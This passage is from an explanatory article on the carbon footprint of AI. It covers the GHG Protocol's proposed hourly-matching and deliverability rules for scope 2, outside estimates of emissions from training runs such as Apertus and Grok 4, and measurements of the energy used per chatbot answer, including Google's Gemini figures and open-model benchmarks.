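Hourly matching means little if the wind farm is on a grid that cannot send power to the data centre. Deliverability is the requirement that a plant could plausibly supply the customer over connected power lines. Some supporters of this requirement cite Norway, which reportedly sells certificates to the rest of Europe for several times more power than its cables could carry. Others cite Texas, which has few power links to other states but a disproportionate share of voluntary clean-power purchases in the United States.

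Nobody can trace electricity from one generator to one customer, even on a single grid. Critics of hourly and regional limits therefore argue that the market-based method records contracts and needs only to stop two buyers from claiming the same megawatt-hour. But the inability to trace electricity doesn't justify using solar certificates to cover electricity used at midnight. Hourly and regional limits rule out physically impossible claims, though they don't prove that the remaining claims describe where the power came from.

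A deliverable, hourly matched purchase may not add any clean power. If the developer buys certificates from a hydroelectric dam that has run for 50 years, the developer's total falls and the carbon intensity of another customer's residual mix rises, but the dam produces the same amount of electricity. Patterson and colleagues call a reduction additional if it would not have happened without the market for credits. For electricity, some standards use a simpler test called incrementality, which accepts only power from new plants. A new plant can pass this test even if its owner would have built it without the buyer, so incrementality is only a rough substitute for additionality.

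### The proposal and the responses

The GHG Protocol began revising its scope 2 guidance in 2022. A working group of about 45 specialists spent two years on the proposal, and the Protocol's standards board voted 10 to 1 in July 2025 to put it to public consultation, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Standard Advances* (2025). The proposal kept both methods but tightened the market-based one. Large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and all certificates would have to come from plants that could deliver power to the user.

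The proposal also covers plants that all customers fund through regulated tariffs or by law. A company could claim its proportional share of their clean power but could not buy another customer's share. If such plants supplied 10% of a grid's electricity, the company could count 120 MWh of the hypothetical run's electricity as clean without buying a certificate.

The working group offered several concessions. Small users could keep annual matching. An early analysis found that this would exempt most companies that report to CDP, a disclosure organisation, although most of the electricity would still be subject to the rule. An AI data centre is unlikely to qualify as a small user, since one that draws 100 MW continuously uses 876 GWh a year, and some respondents suggested starting with customers above 50 GWh. Long-term contracts signed under the old rules might keep their status. Companies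 without hourly meters could use a standard load profile or, as a last resort, spread their annual consumption evenly over the year. Spreading it evenly suits a training run, which draws fairly steady power, better than it suits an office.

The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Respondents rated each change from 1 to 5. The table gives the share who chose 4 or 5, as reported in the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026).

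| Respondents | Support for hourly matching | Support for deliverability |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12% | 19% |
| Industry groups | 12% | 13% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 26% | 29% |
| Consultants | 33% | 48% |
| Academics and researchers | 48% | 46% |
| Non-profit organisations | 49% | 55% |
| Data and software providers | 81% | 80% |
| All respondents | 22% | 30% |

The overall figures mostly reflect who answered. Companies gave 429 of the 909 ratings for hourly matching, and many of them would report higher emissions under the new rule. Data and software providers, who could sell the hourly records, were strongly in favour, but only 21 of them answered. Academics and non-profits, who have less direct commercial interest, were almost evenly divided, with 45% of each group giving hourly matching one of the two lowest ratings.

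Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports that Tim Mohin, the Protocol's chief executive, said "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". The ratings are consistent with his statement, since a respondent can want stricter rules and still reject hourly matching. Some respondents wanted an incrementality test, which the proposal lacks.

The proposal would also change the location-based method by requiring companies to use the most precise emission factor that is free, public and from a credible source. Opinion was split, partly because a company needs hourly consumption data to use an hourly factor. Two companies on the same grid could still calculate their emissions on different bases.

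### Two theories of how accounting cuts emissions

The dispute is about how a reporting rule influences what investors build. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's staff presented the board with two theories, which the meeting summary calls "Three Pillars" and "Market Expansion" (*Independent Standard Board*, 2026).

According to the Three Pillars theory, clean-power purchases cut emissions only if the power comes from new plants and is generated in the same hour and on the same grid as the buyer's use. Midday solar certificates are cheap where solar farms are plentiful, so buying more of them gives developers little reason to build. A company that must cover its use at 3 a.m. on its own grid has to pay for wind, batteries, or plants that can run at any hour, such as geothermal or nuclear. Supporters expect that demand to finance the equipment a grid needs to replace its last fossil plants.

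Google's practice fits this theory. In 2020 it set a goal of running its data centres on clean power from the same grid in every hour by 2030. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, hoped that standards would evolve to certify the approach. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how the company now tracks its clean power with certificates that record the hour it was generated. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, published an open letter in June backing the proposal. The group accepts that zero would become harder to reach and calls this "a strength rather than a defect", because progress towards it would be more credible.

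Much of the evidence comes from computer models of power grids. Supporters cite models by Princeton University, the Technical University of Berlin and the IEA in which hourly matching affects how much clean-power purchases change a grid's emissions. The association of European grid operators supports hourly matching and deliverability, and Britain's system operator found that hourly matching can encourage storage and flexible demand. However, the research on the three pillars links system-wide emissions cuts to all three conditions, and the proposal leaves out the requirement for new plants. It would stop a company from counting solar power against electricity used at night, but not from buying an old dam's certificates. The models are therefore weaker evidence for this proposal than for hourly matching combined with a requirement for new plants.

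According to the Market Expansion theory, simple rules bring in more buyers, who finance more clean power. Annual matching and wide market boundaries let a company combine the demand of hundreds of small sites in one large contract and invest where clean power displaces the most carbon. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run pays for a new solar farm that generates 1,200 MWh. The farm avoids 1,200 tonnes if it displaces coal at 1,000 g per kWh, but only 540 tonnes if it displaces gas at 450 g. A deliverability rule could leave the developer with no scope 2 credit for a farm in the coal region, even though it would avoid more than twice as much there.

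Trellis' *What's next for new rules on power supply emissions* quotes Bob Redlinger, Apple's energy director, warning that the proposal to make each company match by the hour within narrow regions "could actually slow the progress of decarbonization". *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol that tougher Scope 2 reporting* describes a similar objection in a letter to the Protocol from Apple, Amazon and the equipment maker Schneider Electric. In the consultation, 87% of those who opposed hourly matching feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean power, and 86% objected to the cost of data and audits. Some markets also have too little clean power to buy. Respondents reported that the certificates available in Bangladesh fell 65% short of consumption.

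The critics' main evidence is how much clean power companies have bought under the current rules. The Clean Energy Buyers Association, which opposes mandatory hourly matching, counts almost 128 GW of clean capacity that companies with climate commitments have contracted for in the United States since 2014, including plants still under construction. That total does not show how much of the capacity developers would have built anyway. The Protocol cites several studies in which companies could meet their targets under annual rules without contributing much to decarbonisation where renewables are already cheap. It also acknowledges research showing that annual matching can be effective, and cheaper than hourly matching, in some places.

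The two theories differ mainly on two numbers: how much new clean power each purchase causes, and how many purchases would continue under stricter rules. Suppose one in ten megawatt-hours bought under annual matching leads to a new clean megawatt-hour, and hourly matching raises that to one in two. Hourly matching then adds more clean power as long as more than 20% of purchases continue. If the annual figure is already four in ten, more than 80% would have to continue. Nobody has measured either number well enough to settle this, and both probably vary between grids. The case for hourly matching looks strongest where solar power is already abundant, and weakest where a distant buyer's contract is the only way to finance a first wind farm.

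The Protocol is developing an impact statement, a report on the effects of a company's actions that would accompany its emissions inventory. This could resolve part of the conflict, because a company could report the 1,200 tonnes avoided in the coal region without subtracting them from its own emissions.

### The July 2026 decision and the timetable

At the July 2026 meeting, the Protocol's staff suggested two market-based figures, one for each theory, with different rules and permitted claims. For the solar-powered run, a company might report zero on one basis and at least 320 tonnes on the other. In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board favoured developing the idea. The board then asked the working group to do more work on several market-based approaches. It has not decided whether companies would have to report both figures, only one or neither.

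The working group planned to meet in September. Mohin told Trellis that it was unclear whether a separate scope 2 draft would follow. The Protocol is merging its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization, and the two bodies plan to publish a joint draft in the second quarter of 2027. Trellis reports that the joint standard will take effect in 2028, while according to Energy Advice Hub's *GHG Protocol and ISO move closer to a unified carbon accounting standard*, the final text is expected by the end of that year. Until then the 2015 guidance applies, and a company can still report zero scope 2 emissions using annual certificates.

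Hourly figures may become public sooner through companies' climate targets. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets criteria for those targets, published the final text of the second version of its Corporate Net Zero Standard in June 2026 (Holder, 2026, *'We think this is the sweet spot'*). The standard requires major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*. Wright expects some of Britain's largest businesses to have to review tariffs that suppliers market as fully renewable. A major user with the invented run's solar contract would have certificates for 100% of its electricity but disclose an hourly match of 33%.

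## Estimating a training run from published facts

Most developers publish no footprint for their models, so most of the available figures come from outsiders. An outsider uses the same formula as a developer but has to find or guess the inputs: accelerator-hours, server power per accelerator, PUE and grid intensity. Any of these may be wrong, so a careful estimator gives each one a low and a high value and uses them to calculate a low and a high footprint.

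### Finding the accelerator-hours

Some technical reports state the accelerator-hours. Others give the number of chips and the length of the run, which can be multiplied to get the same figure. If a report gives neither, an outsider can estimate the hours from the amount of arithmetic. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust it. Dividing the total number of operations by the chip's speed gives the accelerator-hours. Chips run well below their rated peak speed, and Wang and colleagues assume that an A100 reaches 35% of it and an H100 45%.

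This method can be tested on Apertus, an open model from Switzerland's public research institutions. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Six operations per parameter per token gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 6.74 × 10²⁴ in the developers' report, *Apertus* (2025). The chips are of the H100 generation, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At 45% of that peak, the run would have taken 3.9 million GPU-hours. It took about 6 million by the developers' count, which excludes failures and downtime, because the chips averaged only 32% of peak. Allowing for such overheads, the developers estimate that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.85 million GPU-hours.

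### A worked estimate

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 6.0 million | 8.85 million | The developers' count; 90 days on 4,096 GPUs |
| Power per GPU | 0.56 kW | 0.79 kW | The developers' assumption for a GPU and its processor; their 0.66 kW power cap plus 20% for the network, fans and power supply |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.36 | Assumed for a site cooled with lake water; world average weighted by capacity |
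| Grid intensity | 30 g per kWh | 130 g per kWh | Assumed for Swiss generation; assumed for Swiss consumption, including imports |
| Electricity | 3.7 GWh | 9.5 GWh | |
| Emissions | 110 tonnes | 1,240 tonnes | |

The high figure is 11 times the low one, but all four inputs are unlikely to sit at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, a narrower range is reasonable. Take the geometric mean of the low and high results as the central estimate, then divide and multiply it by

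$$k = \exp\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{high}_i}{\text{low}_i}\right)^2}$$

For Apertus, the central estimate is 370 tonnes and *k* is 2.2, so the range is about 170 to 810 tonnes. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the grid's carbon intensity. The central estimate for electricity is 5.9 GWh, with a range of 4.5 to 7.8 GWh. On a grid at 400 g/kWh, 5.9 GWh would emit about 2,400 tonnes.

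The developers estimate that the run's computing equipment used 5 GWh, without cooling. The comparable figures in this estimate are 3.4 to 7.0 GWh, but the agreement proves little because the hours and most of the power figures come from the developers. An outsider who knew only the number of parameters and tokens and the type of chip would have estimated 3.9 million GPU-hours. At the 0.99 kW per GPU that Latif and colleagues measured on an H100 server, that is 3.9 GWh, about a fifth below the developers' figure. The outsider's estimate would have been too low for hours and too high for power, and these errors partly cancel.

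The 5 GWh figure is itself an estimate, based on an assumed 560 W and the 90-day schedule. Using the 6 million hours actually counted would give 3.4 GWh. The developers do not publish emissions in tonnes, and they describe the computing centre as almost carbon neutral because it relies on hydropower.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next version, uses the same method. Continuing the training of the existing models took about 2 million GPU-hours, or 1.1 GWh. The developers say this figure omits phases missing from their logs, training after the main phase, evaluation, experiments and idle time. They also report that the whole project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, or about 5 GWh, so the continued training accounts for less than a quarter of the allocation.

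### The 2019 estimates

Strubell and colleagues made the best-known estimates by outsiders. They ran published language models for up to a day each, mostly on a single GPU, and repeatedly sampled the power drawn by the GPU, processor and memory. They took the full training time and hardware from the original papers, applied a PUE of 1.58 and converted the result to emissions at the US average of 0.954 lb of CO2e per kWh.

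Their figure for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is easy to reproduce. NVIDIA had reported training it on 64 GPUs in 79.2 hours, and Strubell and colleagues put the machines' power at 12,041.51 W:

$$12.04151 \text{ kW} \times 79.2 \text{ h} \times 1.58 = 1{,}507 \text{ kWh}$$

$$1{,}507 \text{ kWh} \times 0.954 \text{ lb/kWh} = 1{,}438 \text{ lb} = 652 \text{ kg}$$

The same table includes an estimate for an architecture search that became famous. In such a search, a program trains many variants of a model's design and keeps the best. Google researchers had used one to improve the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as it does for a large translation model on eight P100 GPUs, which comes to 274,120 hours. They estimated that the search used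 656,347 kWh and emitted 626,155 lb (284 tonnes), and compared this with the 126,000 lb that an average car emits over its life, including its manufacture.

*MIT Technology Review* reported in a headline that training one AI model can emit "as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes". Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* quotes this among more than twenty press comparisons, several of which attribute the 626,000 lb to unrelated models, including GPT-3. The headline's figure is for a search, not a single training run. Strubell and colleagues give 192 lb for training the large translation model once.

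### The 88-fold correction

Patterson and colleagues, who included the Google researchers behind the search, recalculated the search's emissions in 2021 and got 3.2 tonnes. To save money, the researchers had compared designs on a smaller model instead of the large translation model, using smaller batches of text, and then trained only the best 20 for longer. These details were scattered across several parts of their paper.

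| Correction | Reduces the estimate by | Result (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | | 284 |
| Smaller model, so each step is quicker | 2.3 times | 122 |
| Batches an eighth of the size, so one GPU instead of eight | 8 times | 15.2 |
| Google's TPUs instead of P100 GPUs | 3.3 times | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 times | 3.2 |
| Georgia's grid instead of the American average | No real change | 3.2 |

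Only the two corrections for model and batch size, which together account for a factor of 18.7, fix a mistake. The remaining factor of 4.7 arises because Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, for which the correct figure is 15.2 tonnes, whereas Patterson and colleagues estimated what it emitted at Google.

The 2019 paper nearly avoided the mistake, because its table also lists the search as 32,623 hours on one TPU, almost exactly the time that Patterson and colleagues later used. Strubell and colleagues left the emissions for that line blank because Google had not published the chip's power draw. Google's engineers measured it at 208 W, which over those hours gives the 3.2 tonnes.

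The formula still holds, as does the practice of measuring a short run and scaling it up to a published duration. The estimates for ordinary training runs were, if anything, too low. Strubell and colleagues estimated emissions of 192 lb (87 kg) for the large translation model, whereas Patterson and colleagues' measurements give the 136 kg in the first section. Strubell and colleagues counted 189 W per GPU and Patterson and colleagues 296 W, partly because the later figure includes fans, power supplies and network switches. The failed estimate came from scaling up a run without knowing its configuration.

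A search can also save more emissions than it produces. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the improved design to train one chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search emitted.

A later search at Google shows the value of publishing the inputs. So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, scaled the measured 3.2 tonnes by the ratios of chip time, PUE and grid intensity:

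$$3.2 \times \frac{1{,}145.8}{1{,}360} \times \frac{1.08}{1.10} \times \frac{0.336}{0.431} = 2.06 \text{ tonnes}$$

They also report 29.26 tonnes for two large training runs that tested the new design. But the inputs they print, two runs of 71,800 chip-hours at 343 W, a PUE of 1.08 and 0.055 tonnes per MWh, multiply to 2.9 tonnes. Because the inputs are published, readers can tell that either the total or one of the inputs is wrong by a factor of ten. If the total is wrong, the saving they report for the design falls from 9.75 tonnes (4.7 times the search's emissions) to about 1 tonne (less than half of the search's emissions).

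### Thousands of models at once

Wang and colleagues applied the outsider's method to 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They sorted the models by how much their developers had published about them.

| What is known | How they estimate emissions | Stated error | Share of total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours, or the chip and total operations | Hours × power × PUE × grid intensity, working out the hours from the operations if necessary | 5–15% | 33% |
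| Total operations only | A formula fitted to better-documented models | 40–70% | 60% |
| Parameter count or less | A cruder fitted formula, or the average for similar models | 90–150% | 7% |

When a developer does not name the chip, Wang and colleagues assume an A100 drawing 400 W. They add 20% for the rest of the server and a small fixed allowance for each machine and its network, and apply a PUE of 1.2. If a model's location is unknown, they use the world-average grid intensity of 445 g per kWh.

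The estimated total is about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. It covers only the final training of open models, so it is a lower bound on the industry's emissions.

The researchers tested the method against 292 models whose developers had published emissions. Half of the estimates were within 32% of the published figure, and 74% were within a factor of two. These results slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers first discarded 46 disclosures as unreliable and then trimmed the most extreme errors. In another test, they hid the details of well-documented models and estimated the emissions again. Using only the number of operations, the chip family and the grid, they were off by more than 57% for half the models and by more than 120% for a tenth. They call the estimates "highly stable", which is too generous when the error can more than double a model's footprint.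 A total over thousands of models is more reliable than any single estimate, unless the estimates share a wrong assumption, such as the default chip.

### How little developers disclose

Hugging Face has a standard field for training emissions. Of about 2.1 million models on the site, 2,422 have it filled in and another 126 have descriptions that mention energy or emissions, which together make up under 0.2%. Disclosure is better among the 5,227 widely used models, but still poor.

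| Published for the model | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | 955 | 18% |
| Number of chips | 414 | 8% |
| Training emissions, after Wang and colleagues' checks | 292 | 5.6% |
| Running time | 179 | 3.4% |
| Region | 54 | 1.0% |
| Electricity used | 15 | 0.3% |
| Grid intensity | 5 | 0.1% |

Most developers who publish an emissions total do not publish both the electricity use and the grid intensity behind it, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Some totals are plainly wrong. One text classifier's page gives 0.04 g of CO2e, equivalent to about a second of GPU time. NVIDIA once listed 5,380 tonnes for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is ten times GPT-3's emissions for about a hundredth of the computation. That figure no longer appears on the model's page.

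A developer who published the accelerator-hours, chip type and site would remove most of the guesswork. Wang and colleagues attribute 66% of the variance in their estimates to uncertainty about the number of operations, 27% to the hardware and data centre, and 7% to the grid. The grid's share depends on their assumption that regional carbon intensities are accurate to within 10%. In the Apertus example, by contrast, the choice between two definitions of Swiss electricity affected the estimate more than everything else combined.

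### The largest runs

Developers of the most capable models publish the least, so estimates for them rely on public remarks and guesses about scale. According to Masley, the largest run with a decent estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI started from what xAI had said about Grok 3, assumed how much more computing Grok 4 took, and arrived at 246 million hours on H100 GPUs. It multiplied the hours by the chip's 700 W rating, by three-quarters for typical draw, by 2.03 for the other computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. The result is about 315 GWh, which Epoch AI gives as 310. Before the PUE is applied, these figures imply 1.07 kW per GPU, close to the 0.99 kW that Latif and colleagues metered.

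xAI's data centre in Memphis ran mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time, so Epoch AI used 490 g per kWh, a figure for gas power, and got 154,000 tonnes. At the 364 g of an efficient gas plant the run would have emitted 113,000 tonnes, and at the 571 g of a simple turbine 177,000. If the accelerator-hours could also be 30% too high or too low, the range widens to about 80,000–230,000 tonnes. Epoch AI gives no numerical range but warns that xAI's statements are vague.

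The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts Grok 4's training emissions at 72,816 tonnes. If training used 310 GWh, as Epoch AI estimates, that would mean 235 g per kWh, less than any gas plant emits, so the estimate must assume less electricity or a much cleaner supply. Nobody outside xAI could know the total to five significant figures.

| Model | Stanford HAI (tonnes) | Another estimate (tonnes) |
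|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | 597 | |
| GPT-4 | 5,184 | 12,456–14,994, from leaked hardware details, quoted by Masley |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,930 | 8,176, Wang and colleagues |
| Grok 3 | 59,200 | |
| Grok 4 | 72,816 | 154,000, Epoch AI |

The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B agree well because Meta disclosed its training emissions and many of the inputs. For GPT-4 and Grok 4, whose developers disclosed little, the estimates differ by a factor of two or three. On either estimate, Grok 4's training emitted more than Wang and colleagues' central estimate for all 5,227 open models combined. All of these figures leave out most development work.

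Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year, even though hardware was becoming about 40% more efficient. Masley suggests 40,000–120,000 tonnes for grid-powered runs of roughly Grok 4's generation.

### Cars, flights and citizens

Writers often express a footprint as the emissions of cars, flights or average citizens. The result depends heavily on which car or flight they choose. The table converts the invented run's 480 tonnes using the comparisons in the works above.

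| Comparison | Tonnes each | The invented run equals |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's return flight, New York–San Francisco (Strubell and colleagues) | 0.9 | 533 |
| The same flight (Patterson and colleagues) | 1.2 | 400 |
| The whole aircraft, same route (Patterson and colleagues) | 180 | 2.7 |
| European car for a year (Wang and colleagues) | 1.4 | 340 |
| Car over its life (Strubell and colleagues) | 57 | 8 |
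| Average person for a year (Strubell and colleagues) | 5.0 | 96 |
| American for a year (Epoch AI) | 14.3 | 34 |

A writer can equate the run to 533 flights or to fewer than three, depending on whether they want it to sound large or small. Energy comparisons have the same weakness. Epoch AI says that training Grok 4 took as much energy as powering a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. That figure counts all the energy Americans use, including petrol and heating fuel. The run consumed electricity, and if only electricity is counted, the town would have about 23,000 people.

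Masley has a more basic objection to comparing training with one person's life, which is that training creates a product for a great many people. By the same method, Apple's production of the iPhone 16, which he estimates at about 12 million tonnes, would look terrible, but that total is little help in deciding whether to buy one phone. He would rather compare training with making other popular products, or divide its emissions by the number of users. Dividing a high estimate of 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4 by 100–200 million weekly users gives 75–150 g each, about the footprint of manufacturing a CD.

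Masley's calculation has two weak points. For Grok 4, he divides 154,000 tonnes by the 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, a different product, and gets 171 g per user. If Grok had 50 million users, the figure would be about 3 kg. He also doubles GPT-4's footprint to include "literally everything", because BLOOM's, he says, rose from 25 to 50 tonnes on a full count. But the 50 tonnes leaves out the project's experiments, and including them gives 124 tonnes, about five times the original 25. Multiplying Stanford HAI's figure for GPT-4 by five gives 130–260 g per user, which is still small, so the argument holds for someone deciding whether to use a popular chatbot.

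The per-user comparison does not suit everyone who has a decision to make. Strubell and colleagues wrote for researchers, and argued that training and developing models probably made up a substantial part of many researchers' own emissions. A scientist about to launch a few hundred training runs that nobody else will use can fairly compare the emissions with a citizen's annual footprint. A company choosing where to train, or a regulator judging a permit for gas turbines, needs the total in tonnes, because the turbines emit the same amount however many users it is divided among. Masley accepts that training as a whole may come to use whole percentage points of American electricity.

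## Estimating the footprint of one answer

A trained model uses electricity for every answer it gives. The electricity used for one answer is hard to measure because a server handles many requests at once and nobody can meter them separately. Providers can divide their total measured electricity use by the number of answers, but outsiders have to estimate the energy used per token.

### What determines the energy

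Model size has the largest effect on the footprint of an answer. To generate each token, a chip reads parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the parameters still have to fit in the chips' memory, so such a model needs more chips than its number of active parameters suggests.

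Llopis-Garcia used ML.ENERGY, a University of Michigan benchmark of open models (those anyone can download and run), to estimate the energy of three size classes. A joule (J) is the energy used by one watt in one second, so 1 Wh is 3,600 J.

| Class | Parameters, if all are active | GPU energy per output token | Data-centre electricity for one chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 15 billion | 0.13 J | 0.03 Wh |
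| Middle | 15–70 billion | 0.43 J | 0.10 Wh |
| Frontier | Over 70 billion | 1.60 J | 0.37 Wh |

The last column assumes 928 input tokens, including earlier messages, and 282 output tokens. It also multiplies the GPU energy by 1.98 to cover the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling. Models within a class vary a lot. The three in the frontier class range from 67% below the class average to 55% above it.

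The footprint also depends on the length of the input and output, whose tokens use different amounts of energy. A model processes its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time, so Llopis-Garcia counts an input token as 30% of an output token. He counts a cached token, which the provider has already processed and stored, as 5%. The 5% is a judgement, because nobody has published a measurement of the energy a cached token uses. Reasoning models generate long passages of working before they answer, and every token of this working counts as output, though it is often hidden from the user.

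The energy per token also depends on how many requests share a chip. Suppose a GPU serving one person draws 400 W and writes 50 tokens a second, which is 8 J per token. If it serves 64 people at 25 tokens a second each, it might draw 650 W and write 1,600 tokens a second, or about 0.4 J per token. Each read of the parameters from memory now serves 64 answers. A model on a home computer usually has one user, which helps to explain why it tends to use more energy per token than one in a data centre, a point Adolf (2026) makes in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*. Data centres also use energy on spare machines, which providers keep switched on for surges in demand and for failures.

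### Google's measurement of Gemini

Elsworth and colleagues measured how much electricity Google's Gemini assistant used per prompt in normal service. They listed every model the assistant used, including the small ones that route and rank prompts, and found which machines ran them. They multiplied the power readings from those machines' power supplies by the hours allocated to each model and by the site's PUE, then divided by the number of prompts over at least a day.

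| Component | Energy for the median text prompt, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power supply | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh |

They also calculated the figure using a typical benchmark's method, counting only the accelerators and only the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. This gave 0.10 Wh, which is 0.14 Wh less than their full estimate. Including less efficient sites accounts for 0.04 Wh of the difference, and including the other three components accounts for 0.10 Wh.

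Google's carbon figure uses its market-based rate for 2024, which credits the company's clean-power purchases:

$$0.24 \text{ Wh} \times 94 \text{ g/kWh} = 0.023 \text{ g}$$

Hardware manufacturing and a small amount of direct emissions add 0.010 g, and Google rounds the total to 0.03 g. The grids it used emitted an average of 345 g per kWh. At that rate, the electricity would emit 0.083 g, bringing the total to 0.093 g, about three times the published figure. On a grid that emits 400 g per kWh, the total would be 0.106 g.

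### Objections to the 0.24 Wh

The most serious objection to the 0.24 Wh figure is that it is a median, so multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give Gemini's total. Elsworth and colleagues reply that a few very long prompts, and a few models with little traffic, distort the mean and vary a lot over time. That is a good reason to use the median to describe a typical prompt.

Their median is also unusual. They calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and report the figure for the model that handles the middle prompt. Suppose a light model answers 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh and a heavy one answers 40% at 2 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh and the mean is 0.94 Wh. If the light model's share fell to 49%, the median would jump to 2 Wh, while the mean would rise by only about a fifth.

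Google reports that the median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Some of the factor of 23 may have come from a change in which model handled the median prompt, from a heavier one to a lighter one. Google hasn't published the mix of models, so outsiders cannot check this.

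Google hasn't published the number of tokens in the median prompt, and Llopis-Garcia points out that this prevents a like-for-like comparison with other models. Elsworth and colleagues argue that measurements of a real service are more accurate than benchmarks, which run open models on lightly used machines. Both points hold, so Google's figure is good evidence about Gemini's typical text prompt in May 2025 but weak evidence about any particular model.

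The study also covers only text, not images or video. It leaves training for future work, and training's share per answer depends on how many answers the model eventually gives. Elsworth and colleagues exclude the internet connection and the user's device because Google doesn't control them. The connection hardly matters, since Llopis-Garcia quotes an estimate that it adds 0.17–0.43% of serving emissions.

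### Other published figures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave no method, so readers cannot tell whether the figure includes idle machines or cooling, which models it covers, or whether "average" means the mean.

In July 2025, the French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment made with France's environment agency and the consultancy Carbone 4. It gives 1.14 g of CO2e for a 400-token answer from its assistant, excluding training. That is 38 times Google's 0.03 g and 12 times Google's figure at grid-average intensity. The gap is odd because Mistral assumed French electricity, which emits only about 53 g per kWh. At that intensity, an answer would have to use 21 Wh for electricity alone to account for 1.14 g. Manufacturing the hardware, or running servers with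 few users, probably explains much of the figure.

| Estimate | Energy | At 400 g per kWh | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Google) | 0.24 Wh | 0.10 g | Servers, idle machines, cooling and power supply |
| Average ChatGPT query (OpenAI) | 0.34 Wh | 0.14 g | Not stated |
| Query to a model of over 200 billion parameters (Microsoft) | 0.31 Wh | 0.12 g | Servers, cooling and power supply |
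| Chat answer, frontier class (Llopis-Garcia) | 0.37 Wh | 0.15 g | Servers, idle machines, cooling and power supply |

The Microsoft figure comes from *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, which models the energy use of large-scale serving rather than measuring it. The middle half of its estimates falls between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. All four figures are about a tenth of a 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt, which writers still repeat.

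The agreement with Google's measurement is only limited support for Llopis-Garcia's method, because he took his allowance for idle machines from Google's study and his result depends on the class of model assumed. If the median Gemini prompt goes to a model in the middle class, his method gives 0.10 Wh, well under half of what Google measured. He concludes that his figures for that class are more likely too low than too high.

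### Why benchmarks disagree

Elsworth and colleagues found two published measurements of energy use that differ sixfold for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. One implies about 1.7 Wh per prompt (about 580 prompts per kWh), and the other about 0.28 Wh (about 3,600 prompts per kWh).

The estimates from AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY probably differ mainly because of the number of requests that share the chip. AI Energy Score, a benchmark on Hugging Face, sends one request at a time so that every model faces the same conditions. ML.ENERGY groups many requests together to imitate a busy commercial service. Differences in prompts, answer length and the treatment of energy use beyond the GPU add to the gap. AI Energy Score counts only GPU energy and suggests adding 30% for the rest of the server, while some published versions of ML.ENERGY's results double the GPU energy.

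The same benchmark can also give several energy estimates for one model. From ML.ENERGY's February 2026 data, Llopis-Garcia kept the set-ups that generate at least 20 tokens a second for each user, a comfortable reading speed, and chose the most efficient. Averaging all the qualifying set-ups instead multiplies the GPU energy estimate by 2.1 for small models, 2.9 for mid-sized ones and 2.4 for frontier ones. A company with millions of users probably runs closer to the best case than one with a few hundred.

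A benchmark that runs requests one at a time is reasonable for comparing models, but it overstates the energy a busy service uses per answer. The set-up that handles many requests at once is a better guide to the footprint, and the average can serve as a high estimate.

### Estimating closed models from open ones

Neither benchmark can measure Claude, GPT or Gemini, because their developers don't release the models. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published a comparison of how much energy its models use.

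In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, founded by the researchers Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, released a method for estimating the energy use of closed models. The method, called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), has four steps.

1. Run more than 20 open models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware, and record speed and energy with different numbers of chips and simultaneous requests. The group made over 2,400 test runs.
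2. Match each closed model to the five open models whose performance is closest to its own.
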